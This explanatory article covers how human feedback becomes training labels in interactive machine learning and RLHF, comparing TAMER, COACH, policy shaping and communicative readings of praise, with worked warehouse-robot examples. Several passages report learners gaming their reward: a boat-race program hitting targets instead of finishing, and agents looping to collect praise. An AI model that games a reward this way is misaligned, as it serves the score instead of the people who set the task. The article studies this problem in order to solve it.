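# How human teacher feedback becomes training labels in interactive machine learning

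## The steps from a teacher's response to a training label

Interactive machine learning is a family of methods in which a person trains a computer system by responding to its behaviour. The system can be a robot, a game-playing program, or a chatbot's language model. Engineers use these methods when they cannot define good behaviour in advance, or when defining it would take as much work as solving the task. Researchers also use the terms human-in-the-loop machine learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF); the second is the usual term when the system is a language model.

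An exchange between the teacher (a person) and the learner (the system being trained) usually starts with a query, which is what the learner presents to the teacher, such as a clip of a robot arm or two answers to the same question. The response is what the teacher then does, such as pressing a key, choosing a clip or doing nothing. Software converts the response into a label, which can be a number, an ordering or a target to imitate, and the learner trains on that label. The learner has no access to what the teacher was thinking, so every conversion depends on assumptions about what people mean by their responses. A wrong assumption produces bad data even when the teacher made no mistake.

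### One thumbs-down, step by step

*Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021), by Cui, Koppol and colleagues, uses a warehouse robot that restocks shelves as its running example. Suppose this robot takes a jar from a crate, lifts it, carries it to a shelf and sets it down. A worker who watched the whole movement then presses thumbs-down.

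The robot learns by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system acts, observes the results and adjusts. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) defines the standard terms. A state is the situation at one moment, such as where the arm is, what the camera shows and which shelves are full. An action is what the robot does next. A transition function gives the probability that an action in one state leads to some other state. The reward function gives a number, R(s, a), for taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the learner looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ before it is added to the total.

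A designer can write the reward function by hand for a toy problem such as a simple grid world, where −1 for every time step and 1 for reaching the goal is enough. Real tasks are harder because the designer has to foresee how a high score and good behaviour can differ. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a program in a boat race that learned to hit special targets along the track, which scored best, instead of heading for the finish. Software can instead estimate a reward function from a teacher's responses.

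This example of the estimate uses invented numbers. The robot's log holds four pairs of state and action: grasp, lift, carry and place. Software codes the thumbs-down as −1 and attaches it to the last pair. The reward model, a program that predicts the reward for any such pair, had predicted 0.2 for this placement. Training closes part of the gap between the prediction and the label. If it closes half, the prediction drops to −0.4. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher predicted reward, and the robot places the next jar somewhere else on the shelf. The worker will judge that attempt too, so each label affects what the worker sees next.

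If the software had attached −1 to all four pairs, the same press would have taught the robot that its grasp was bad, which may be what the worker meant. People respond late, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that a response may refer to one state or to the entire sequence. The problem of deciding which behaviour a response refers to is called credit assignment. A response can even refer to future behaviour. Cui and colleagues cite experiments by Thomaz and colleagues (2006) in which people's ratings also reflected what they expected the learner to do next.

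It is also unclear what standard the worker is using. The worker may find the placement bad in itself, worse than the robot's last attempt, or worse than what a colleague would have done. If the standard rises as the robot improves, the worker can approve of a placement in the first week and disapprove of the same placement in the fourth. Cui and colleagues suggest that a rating may be closer to an advantage (how much better an action is than what the learner would do on average in that state) than to the reward for entering a state.

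The label also doesn't record how strongly the teacher feels. A jar that faces the wrong way and a jar about to fall both produce −1. The circumstances in which the teacher pressed the button may supply some of this missing information. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that when chatbot users are free to rate an answer or ignore it, a rating tends to mark a very good or a very bad one. A thumbs-down from a paid rater who must judge every answer is weaker evidence of strong feeling. By the same logic, silence can count as mild agreement when the teacher is free to respond, although a silent teacher may just be away. Cui and colleagues report that reading silence as approval may speed up learning, but they expect the direction and size of the effect to depend on the domain.

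### Measurement and translation

Metz and colleagues, who surveyed 141 papers, give the conversion a formal shape. Their starting point is the measurement, m, a record of what the interface captured: which button, which position of a slider, spoken words, a facial expression, the time the person took to think. A translation algorithm φ maps this record to something a reward model can learn from:

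φ: m → (𝒯, r_fb)

Here 𝒯 is the target, the behaviour the feedback applies to, and r_fb is the feedback value. The target can be a single state-action pair, a segment, a whole episode or the robot's behaviour in general. Absolute feedback has one target and a numeric value, whereas the value of relative feedback is a relation (better, worse or equal) between several targets.

Metz and colleagues say that for buttons and sliders, φ may pass the measurement through unchanged, and they report that most work in machine learning assumes this. For the robot's thumbs-down, the value −1 can pass through this way, but somebody still had to choose the target. Typically an interface designer did so by deciding that the button rates the clip on the screen. If the worker was reacting only to the grasp, that decision introduced an error into the label. Speech needs more processing. A sentiment classifier,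 a program that detects approval or disapproval in text, can turn a remark into −1, 0 or +1, but any remark it misreads becomes a wrong label.

The same framework also covers context. Software can record signs of the teacher's tiredness or knowledge, the state of the interface and the state of the learner, and use them to adjust how it interprets a response. For example, it could train separate reward models for different groups of users. It also matters who chose the behaviour being judged. A system that asks for feedback can account for how it selected the behaviours it showed, but people who volunteer feedback make that selection themselves. If workers press a button mostly when something goes wrong, the data will over-represent failures, and software that treats the data as a random sample will underestimate how well the robot performs.

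### Showing, categorizing, sorting and evaluating

A designer can ask the teacher for responses other than a thumbs-down. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) classifies the alternatives into four kinds of interaction, based on how many actions the learner presents, how many the teacher returns, how many options the teacher has for stepping in, and how many different responses are possible.

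In showing, the learner presents no behaviour and the teacher demonstrates the task. In categorizing, the teacher gives a whole behaviour one label from a fixed set, such as a thumbs-down. In sorting, the teacher puts two or more behaviours in order. In evaluating, the teacher either marks the good and bad parts of a single behaviour (a critique) or replaces some of its actions (a correction). The term "evaluating" can be confusing because many researchers, including Metz and colleagues, count thumbs-up and thumbs-down as evaluative feedback.

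The counts are easy to work out for a movement of T = 4 steps with a = 4 possible actions at each step: left, right, lower and release.

| Kind of interaction | Actions in the query | Possible responses | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing: demonstrate a placement | 0 | aᵀ | 4⁴ = 256 |
| Categorizing: thumbs up or down | T = 4 | number of labels | 2 |
| Sorting: order two movements | 2T = 8 | 2! | 2 |
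| Sorting: order three movements | 3T = 12 | 3! | 6 |
| Evaluating: mark each step good or bad | T = 4 | 2ᵀ | 2⁴ = 16 |
| Evaluating: replace the actions at i chosen steps | T = 4 | aⁱ | 4² = 16 for i = 2 |

In the row for corrections, the teacher has already chosen which two steps to change. If the teacher could change any or all of the steps, a correction could produce any of the 256 possible movements, just as a demonstration can.

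These numbers set an upper limit on how much information one response can convey. A choice between two equally likely answers carries one bit, and a choice among 256 equally likely answers carries eight. Real responses carry less because some answers are more likely than others. Most of the 256 movements would drop the jar in the wrong place, so nobody would demonstrate them. The learner gains little from an answer it could have predicted, which is the idea behind information gain, a common measure for selecting queries. The counts also don't measure effort. In a user study by Koppol and colleagues, participants found evaluating more mentally demanding than showing, even though evaluating offers fewer possible responses.

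A short list of responses also limits what the teacher can express. If the robot offers two bad grasps, the teacher can rank them but cannot indicate what a good grasp would be. A teacher who can perform the task could show this with a demonstration. Some designers add a button for "about equal", since a forced choice between near-identical options looks the same in the data as a firm preference.

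Each kind of response also needs its own interpretation, and Cui and colleagues describe the usual ones. Software that learns from demonstrations typically treats the demonstrated action as the best available. A rating becomes a number for the reward model to reproduce. A choice between two movements becomes a constraint that the model should score the chosen movement higher, whatever the exact scores. This constraint does not require either movement to be optimal, so a learner can end up performing better than its teacher. A correction becomes evidence that the altered movement is better than the original.

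### How the choice of interaction reaches the trained system

Cui and colleagues connect these pieces in a graph that runs from the designer's choice of interaction to the trained system's performance. Its four labelled relationships are feedback interpretation, user experience, teaching quality and data implication. The choice of interaction affects the training data in two ways, one of which is through its effect on the teacher.

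Feedback interpretation is the direct way software turns a teacher's responses into training data. It begins with the queries available to the system. Suppose a robot can make ten movements from its current position. Showing allows one query, a request for a demonstration. Categorizing and evaluating each allow ten, one for each movement. Sorting in pairs allows 45, one for each pair of movements, which gives the system more queries to choose from but also more that could waste the teacher's time.

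The indirect route starts with user experience, meaning how the teacher perceives the queries. Cui and colleagues include mental effort, ease of use and the teacher's picture of the learner. If the robot updates between batches of feedback, the worker can see what it still gets wrong and concentrate on that. Collecting all the feedback before training makes the session shorter, but the worker can't see whether the robot is improving. The teacher's experience then affects teaching quality, which is the accuracy of the feedback. Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, can earn more by answering quickly than by answering carefully. A clumsy interface limits how precise even a careful teacher can be, and an interface that some people cannot use excludes them from the data.

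Data implication connects the training data to what the learner can eventually do. The survey considers the data's noise, distribution and quantity. Noise means wrong labels. Distribution means which situations the labels cover. For example, a robot whose labels all come from a brightly lit aisle may fail in a dim one. Quantity is limited by how long each example takes to give. Demonstrations on a physical robot are slow, so a designer who has teachers show the task may have to work with few examples.

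The graph's individual parts have more evidence behind them than the graph as a whole. Psychologists have long linked heavier mental workload to worse performance, and machine learning researchers know how noisy data affects a model. But in 2021, Cui and colleagues knew of no study that had directly tested whether differences in the teacher's experience change what the learner learns. Jeon and colleagues (2020) had made the main attempt until then to compare kinds of feedback by their information content, but they assumed that teachers answer optimally, which rules out any effect of the teacher's experience on the answers.

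### Labels from people in current language models

Laboratories that train language models still collect labels from people. Anthropic engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning, and adds that the company may train on chats that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons. OpenAI is less specific. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.2. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, subject to opt-outs, and data that experienced professionals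 helped to create, but does not mention preference labels. Both companies also train on synthetic data, which other models generate, and neither company's summary gives the share of labels that comes from people.

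## What a teacher's approval or disapproval measures

Learning software usually receives a teacher's thumbs-up as the number +1. The designer has to decide what that number measures, and researchers have built learners on at least five different interpretations. The choice hardly matters when a robot gets +1 for a good grasp, because the robot will tend to repeat the grasp under any of these interpretations. It matters much more when a teacher praises an action that repairs an earlier mistake.

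Suppose the warehouse robot has to take a jar to aisle 3. At the junction it drives a short way into aisle 4, then turns back. The worker presses nothing when the robot enters the wrong aisle but presses thumbs-up when it turns back. A colleague would understand that turning back was right and that the robot should not have entered aisle 4, but the robot receives only the +1 for the turn.

### Praise as a reward to add up

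A designer can pass the +1 to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as the reward for that step. The value of an action is then the feedback it earns now plus all the feedback that can follow, with later feedback discounted:

Q(s, a) = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the feedback for taking action a in state s, f₁ is the feedback for the next step, and so on. The formula assumes the robot chooses its later actions to maximize the total. In each state, the robot takes the action with the highest Q.

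The label gives the robot a reward of +1 for turning back in aisle 4. The robot can only earn that reward again by re-entering the aisle, so entering it gains value even though nobody praised that step. If the worker keeps ignoring the entry and praising the turn back, the robot collects +1 on every second step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is about 50, while a correct delivery in three praised steps earns less than 3, so the robot learns to drive in and out of aisle 4 indefinitely.

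*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes the same effect in a pigeon that gets food for each step towards a button. Stepping away from the button becomes valuable because the bird can then step towards it again. A teacher can prevent this by punishing every step in the wrong direction. In the warehouse, a −1 on the way into aisle 4 and a +1 on the way out add up to −0.01 after discounting, which is just enough to make the detour a net loss. But the worker then has to catch every wrong turn, and a complicated task allows many.

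If the teacher can supply suitable rewards, summing them lets the designer use existing reinforcement learning methods unchanged and define a goal instead of a route. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, give the example of a reward of 0 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. A robot with that reward could find a route its teacher didn't know about, or a new route when something blocks the old one.

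### Positive circuits

A robot can get stuck in a loop without making any mistake first. Suppose the worker praises every step, the shelf is three steps away, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Finishing earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97, because the praise stops when the task ends. Driving back and forth forever earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Finishing would match that only if the last step earned 100. With γ = 0.9 the last step would have to earn 10, and with γ = 0.7 about 3.3. With γ = 1, the conventional setting for tasks that end at a goal, no finite reward is enough.

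Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. Teachers rarely criticize as much as they praise, which makes the problem more serious. Knox and Stone added up the feedback from 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than criticism even though their programs could not clear ten lines a game.

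Knox and Stone tested how this bias affects a learner by fitting a reward model to the key presses of each of the 19 people who had trained the car. A reinforcement learning algorithm then maximized each model's reward at various discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible driving, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The cars that drove worst generally collected the most predicted praise. However, these people had trained cars that considered only immediate reward, and they might have taught differently if they had seen a car going round in circles.

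A second experiment addressed this objection. Online participants trained a simulated robot to cross a maze of 30 squares, and each robot used one of five discount factors while it was being trained. Performance got steadily worse as the discount factor rose. Success differed greatly between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not statistically significant. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with net praise. Some teachers tried to adapt. One participant in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had any effect.

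Knox and Stone later found a partial remedy that keeps the summed reward. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they stopped treating the goal as the end of the learner's experience. A warehouse robot would then go straight from the shelf to the next jar, and praise for the next delivery would count towards the value of finishing this one. If every step earns +1, finishing is now worth 100 too, and a little extra praise at the shelf makes it the better choice. The paper reports that, with this change, people successfully trained learners that looked far ahead for the first time. The remedy worked less well when the software updated its value estimates mainly for situations close to the learner's current one, and generally positive feedback caused problems again. This could affect a robot in a large warehouse, which may not have time to update every estimate at every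 step.

### Praise as a complete judgement of the action

The loops disappear if the robot stops adding up future praise. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework that works this way. They assume that an attentive teacher has already thought about where an action leads. The worker who praises the turn knows that it takes the robot back towards aisle 3, so the +1 already includes the long-term benefit. If the robot added future praise, it would count that benefit twice.

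TAMER learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the teacher's feedback h for an action, and corrects it by regression after each response. In the simplest case, where the software stores one number for each pair of state and action, the rule is:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α(h − Ĥ(s, a))

The step size α sets how much of the error each update removes. The robot then takes whichever action has the highest Ĥ in its current state. This is the same as setting γ = 0. When the teacher presses nothing, TAMER makes no update, since the teacher may have stopped watching. (It also allows for the delay in people's responses.)

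If α = 0.5 and the prediction for turning back in aisle 4 starts at 0, one thumbs-up raises it to 0.5. The prediction for continuing down the aisle is still 0, so next time the robot turns back. Praise for turning back does not change the predictions at the junction, so the robot is no more or less likely to enter aisle 4. It will keep making the wrong turn and correcting it until the worker presses thumbs-down at the junction or praises the right turn there.

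In the 2009 experiments, people without special training taught TAMER programs to perform well at two tasks, and the programs needed fewer attempts than ones that learned from a programmed reward. The maze experiment also supports the approach, since robots with γ = 0 did best. However, Ĥ stores only what to do in each situation. If a pallet blocks the route to aisle 3, the robot has no record of where the route was supposed to lead, and the worker has to teach the detour.

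Treating feedback as a fixed quantity for the software to predict is also a problem, because a teacher's standards may change during training. Knox and Stone expected teachers to raise their standards as the learner improved, and recommended regression methods that can track a changing target. They had not tested whether teachers do this. If they do, the software can adapt by discarding older labels, though those labels were not wrong when the teacher gave them.

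### Praise as a comparison with the robot's usual behaviour

A teacher with rising standards may be judging each action against what the learner normally does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, model this with the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might choose. Both are values in the task the teacher has in mind, not totals of the praise the teacher gives.

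Suppose that in aisle 4 turning back is worth 6 and carrying on is worth 1, and that the robot turns back 20% of the time. The average value of its choices is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so turning back has an advantage of +4 and deserves strong praise. Once the robot turns back 90% of the time, the average is 5.5 and the advantage is only +0.5. Turning back is still worth 6, but the robot has less left to learn, so a worker whose praise fades in this way is giving accurate feedback throughout.

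The learning algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It has no model of the teacher's reward. It uses each response directly in a policy-gradient update, which changes the settings θ of the policy so that the action becomes more or less likely:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

In this formula, f is the feedback, π(s, a) is the current probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in the settings that raises that probability fastest. Suppose the policy has one adjustable preference for turning back and one for carrying on, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax formula. With α = 0.5, a single +1 raises the probability of turning back from 20% to about 36%. As in TAMER, the choice at the junction changes only if the two situations share settings.

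If the teacher's feedback matches the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change can improve. This also holds if the teacher is too harsh or too kind, as long as the bias is the same for every action in a given state.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge this way by having online participants train a virtual dog with feedback on a scale from −50 to 50. The dog had to reach a goal as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and programmed its moves in advance. For two rounds, a bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route, and the researchers compared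 the feedback on its first step.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean response to the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if they had watched a bad dog and to criticize it if they had watched a better one. This is hard to explain if feedback depends only on the state and the action, as TAMER and several other methods assume. The results fit the exact advantage formula less well. An alright dog that takes its usual step does no better or worse than its average, so the advantage is zero, yet the people who had watched that dog were the harshest. The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant, and individual answers varied a lot, with standard deviations above 20 in every group.

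The formula also can't account for negative feedback on the best available action. An advantage compares the actions available in one state, so the best of them can never have a negative advantage. A month later, when the robot hardly ever takes the wrong aisle, the worker may see it turn back in aisle 4 and press thumbs-down out of annoyance that it went in at all. COACH would then make turning back less likely, and the robot would stay in the wrong aisle more often.

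MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed on the two that combined earlier lessons. One test shows how a reward can make a robot trained with TAMER abandon a correct action. The trainer taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many quick rewards that added up to a large number, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single, smaller reward, it drove forward.

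Suppose the predictions were 4 for staying and 3 for driving. If the trainer gives staying a reward of 1 and the update closes half the gap, the prediction for staying drops to 2.5 and driving becomes the better choice. This cannot happen in COACH, where any positive response makes the action more likely. The comparison is only a demonstration, though, because the trainer was one of the paper's authors and used teaching techniques that suit COACH.

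### Praise as evidence about the right action

People also make mistakes, and a single thumbs-up may be one of them. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each response as uncertain evidence about whether an action is right. Their method needs an estimate of the teacher's reliability, C, which is the probability that a response is correct. If d is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for an action in a given state, the probability that the action is right is:

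P(right) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

Suppose the worker is right 80% of the time, so C = 0.8. After one thumbs-up for turning back in aisle 4, the probability that turning back is correct is 0.8. A second thumbs-up raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. One approval and one disapproval return it to 0.5. If C is 0.5, the worker is guessing, and feedback doesn't change the probability.

The robot can combine this evidence with what it has learned from another reward, such as a programmed bonus for deliveries. It multiplies the two probabilities for each action, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose its own experience gives turning back a 30% chance of being the best action and carrying on a 70% chance. After one thumbs-up for turning back, the products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for turning back and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for carrying on, which has had no feedback. After rescaling, the robot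 turns back 41% of the time.

Griffith and colleagues also assume that only one action in each state is right, so approval of one action counts against all the others. Carrying on then gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the same thumbs-up raises turning back to 63%. The robot learns faster this way, but only if each state has a single right action.

Policy shaping doesn't add praise to the robot's reward, so the robot can't get stuck in a loop collecting it. The designer also doesn't have to decide how many points a thumbs-up is worth compared with a delivery. Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured the gain over the same learner without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward. With a teacher who always responded correctly, policy shaping gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the feedback to the game's reward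 gained 0.54 and 0.11. With a teacher who responded half the time and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping was still ahead in Frogger, but in Pac-Man it gained 0.13 and a rival method gained 0.25.

In all these tests, the teacher was a program that followed the method's assumptions, and the learner knew the true value of C. So the tests show how well the method works if teachers behave as the formula assumes, but not whether people behave that way.

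In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested the method with 26 volunteers, who judged Pac-Man's moves in recorded games. The researchers set C to 0.7 and trained a learner on each person's judgements. On one game board, learners averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with the human teachers. On a harder board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated teacher marked every departure from one winning strategy as wrong, while people approved of other moves that could also win. The higher scores with human teachers may therefore be due as much to the simulation's narrow standard as to the quality of human feedback.

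Cederborg and colleagues also argue that this reading is easier for teachers than a summed reward. With a summed reward, the teacher has to make sure that causing a problem loses more points than fixing it later earns, so the worker in aisle 4 would have to keep track of the points given during the detour. If praise is evidence about the action, the worker only has to recognize that turning back was right.

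The formula treats each response as independent evidence, though, and Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. Suppose the worker mistakenly believes that a jar belongs in aisle 4 and approves of carrying on ten times. With C = 0.8, the robot becomes more than 99.999% certain that carrying on is right, although all ten presses come from one mistake. A different error occurs when a teacher's standards rise: early praise and later criticism of the same turn cancel out, and the robot treats a consistent teacher as unreliable. The Pac-Man study could not reveal this problem because the volunteers judged recordings of a player, which never improved in response to their feedback.

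### Praise as a message

A human colleague who got a thumbs-up for leaving aisle 4 would probably not go there with the next jar. None of the methods so far draws that conclusion from a single press. To reach it, a learner has to ask what the teacher is trying to get it to do, and use the praise as a clue. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, write this as a Bayesian inference about the target policy π\*, the complete behaviour the teacher wants:

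P(π\* | feedback) ∝ P(π\*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π\*) × …

P(π\*) is the learner's estimate, before any feedback, of the probability that the teacher wants policy π\*. Each of the other terms is the probability that a teacher who wanted that policy would have responded as this one did.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the jar belonging in aisle 3, 4 or 5, and models the worker's responses as correct 80% of the time. The worker would then praise the robot for leaving aisle 4 with probability 0.8 if the jar belongs in aisle 3 or 5, but only 0.2 if it belongs in aisle 4. After the worker praises this move once, the probability of aisle 4 falls from 1/3 to 1/9. This gives the robot a reason to avoid the wrong turn at the junction, although the worker has never responded to anything it did there.

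Ho and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for this reading in their 2017 paper. A learner that works only for praise has no reason to continue once the teacher leaves. But a child whose mother encourages her to keep trying to open a box continues after her mother has gone, because she took the encouragement to mean that she was making progress.

Ho and colleagues tested which kind of learner people's feedback suits. In their task, a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles has to follow a path to a house in four moves without entering a garden. People who treat rewards as incentives should avoid giving the dog net praise for walking in a circle, while people who treat rewards as signals can praise every correct move without worrying about the total.

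*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) first reported an experiment in which 39 people each responded to 24 single moves, each by a different dog. They used a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (treats). The researchers added up the responses along a six-move loop that follows the path, cuts through the garden and returns to the start. On average, a dog walking this loop would have earned +1.20. A 2019 analysis of the experiment found that 36 of the 39 people had rewarded at least one such loop. Most participants also said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, so they did not think dogs were indifferent to the total.

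The mixed scale may have confused people if shocks and treats are incentives while scolding and praise are messages. Ho and colleagues tested this with 80 new participants. Half used a scale with only physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used one with only verbal responses. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people gave feedback that contained loops with net praise, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

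People might still withdraw the extra praise as a dog improves. In another experiment, 37 people trained a dog that improved over several simulated days, whatever they did. On the last day it walked the six-move loop and earned +0.67 on average. When 41 other people first watched a dog perform perfectly for seven days, the loop earned +0.19, which was not statistically different from zero. Praise for the correct moves along the way had faded, but only to 0.43. An exact advantage would have been zero by then, because a dog that always makes the same move does no better than its average by making it again.

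The hardest test of the incentive reading was a set of three studies, each with 180 people, in which participants trained a dog (in one study, a virtual child) that learned from their feedback. Some learners maximized the sum of their rewards, and others treated rewards as signals of correct moves. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the signal-reading learners reliably went into the house. The reward-maximizing learners moved around on the path collecting praise, and their teachers did not reduce the rewards for those moves. The learners that were best at maximizing reward tended to be the hardest to teach. Simulations had shown that every type could learn the task in the time available from a teacher who punished wrong moves and praised only the arrival at the house, but few people taught that way.

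These results are strong evidence against summing people's praise in tasks of this kind, but weaker evidence for a learner that reasons about the teacher's intentions. A TAMER-style learner, which ignores future praise, would also have avoided the loops, and the studies did not include one. The most successful learner in two of the three studies considered all 2,592 ways of assigning one move to each tile and treated them as equally likely at the start. Feedback on one tile therefore gave it no information about the others, so it was in effect doing policy shaping. The other signal-reading learner started with narrower expectations about what teachers want, which didn't suit the task, and it learned more slowly at first.

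Some people also praised incorrect moves. In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 people rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" first. In the warehouse, a worker who teaches this way might praise the robot for leaving aisle 4, whichever way it went next. A robot that took the praise as approval of its exact move would also learn to prefer that direction, which the worker didn't mean to teach.

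More recent evidence that people regard punishment as a message comes from studies of people punishing other people. Mott and Solomon (2025) compared punishments directed at a person with those directed at the person's actions. Some recipients mistook one kind for the other, and participants predicted these recipients' behavior based on the punishment the recipients believed they had received. These predictions suggest that people expect the effect of a punishment to depend on how the recipient understands it, but they don't show how recipients actually behave. A robot that receives only a −1 has very little information with which to interpret the punishment.

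## Matching signals to behaviour when feedback is late, broad or absent

TAMER, COACH and policy shaping interpret praise differently, but each attaches it to a particular action. That is easy when the learner acts slowly. If a program places less than one Tetris piece a second, its teacher has time to respond to every placement. But a robot arm can make several small movements a second, so it is already doing something else by the time its teacher presses thumbs-down. Slowing the robot would help, but Knox and Stone point out that this can change the character of a task and may be impossible with a physical machine such as a helicopter in flight.

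### Spreading one press over several steps

TAMER deals with fast actions by dividing the credit for a press among recent steps. The designer chooses a probability density f(x) for the delay x between an event and the teacher's response. The credit for a step is then the probability that the teacher was responding to it:

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from (press time − end of step) to (press time − start of step)

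The credits add up to 1. Knox and Stone give no weight to delays under 0.2 seconds, because people cannot react that fast.

Suppose the arm starts a new movement every 0.3 seconds, beginning at 0. It lowers a jar, lets go too early, pulls back and turns towards the crate. The worker presses thumbs-down at 1.0 s. If the worker's reaction delay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the worker was responding to something that happened between 0.2 s and 0.8 s.

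| Movement | Time | Overlap with the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the jar | 0–0.3 s | 0.1 s | 1/6 |
| Let go | 0.3–0.6 s | 0.3 s | 1/2 |
| Pull back | 0.6–0.9 s | 0.2 s | 1/3 |
| Turn | 0.9–1.2 s | 0 s | 0 |

TAMER compares the press with the credit-weighted average of its predictions for these steps, then divides the correction among the steps in proportion to their credit. If all the predictions start at 0 and the step size is 0.5, the −1 lowers the prediction for letting go by 0.25, for pulling back by 0.17 and for lowering by 0.08. Half of the total reduction therefore goes to pulling back and lowering, which were harmless. This should matter less over many deliveries, because those two movements will also receive praise when the arm lets go at the right moment.

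Errors from a wrong assumption about the delay do not average out in this way. If the designer assumed delays of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, the window would run from 0.6 s to 0.8 s, and all the blame would be assigned to pulling back. A worker who is always slower than the designer expected causes the same error with every press, so more feedback reinforces the error. A very wide window avoids this mistake but makes each press less precise. With delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds, one press would cover about 13 movements of this length, and none would get more than 8% of the credit.

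Knox and Stone used a delay window of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for their simulated car, which acted about every 150 milliseconds. They did not compare different windows, so the experiment doesn't show how much error in the window a learner can tolerate. The right window probably depends on the task, since people in a study they cite (Hockley, 1984) responded more slowly when they had more items to search through.

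### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER programs used a linear model, which predicts feedback from a weighted sum of features that a designer has chosen. A camera image contains tens of thousands of numbers, and a weighted sum of pixels says little about whether a jar is upright. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the linear model with a neural network and also changed how the software uses the delay. Each recent step now has its own error:

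loss = w · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

As in TAMER, h is the feedback and Ĥ(s, a) is the prediction. The weight w is the step's credit from the delay formula.

The two methods can respond differently to the same press. Suppose earlier feedback has brought the prediction for letting go early down to −2, while the predictions for lowering and pulling back are still 0. With the credits in the table, the weighted average is −1. Another thumbs-down, which counts as −1, matches that average, so TAMER changes nothing. Deep TAMER compares each step's prediction with −1 separately. It raises the prediction for letting go and lowers the other two, so a harmless movement that often occurs next to a bad one can end up with a poor prediction.

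Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER on the Atari game Bowling, using the two latest screens (51,200 numbers) as input. Training a large network on that input would take far more feedback than one person can give, so they first trained part of it, the encoder, without a teacher. The encoder learned to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct them. The researchers then kept the encoder fixed and used the teacher's feedback to train only a small network on top of it.

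The software also reused old feedback. It stored every response with the steps it might refer to, and trained on samples from this store every 10 steps, whereas teachers responded only about once every 25 steps. A new response also triggered an immediate update so that the teacher could see its effect.

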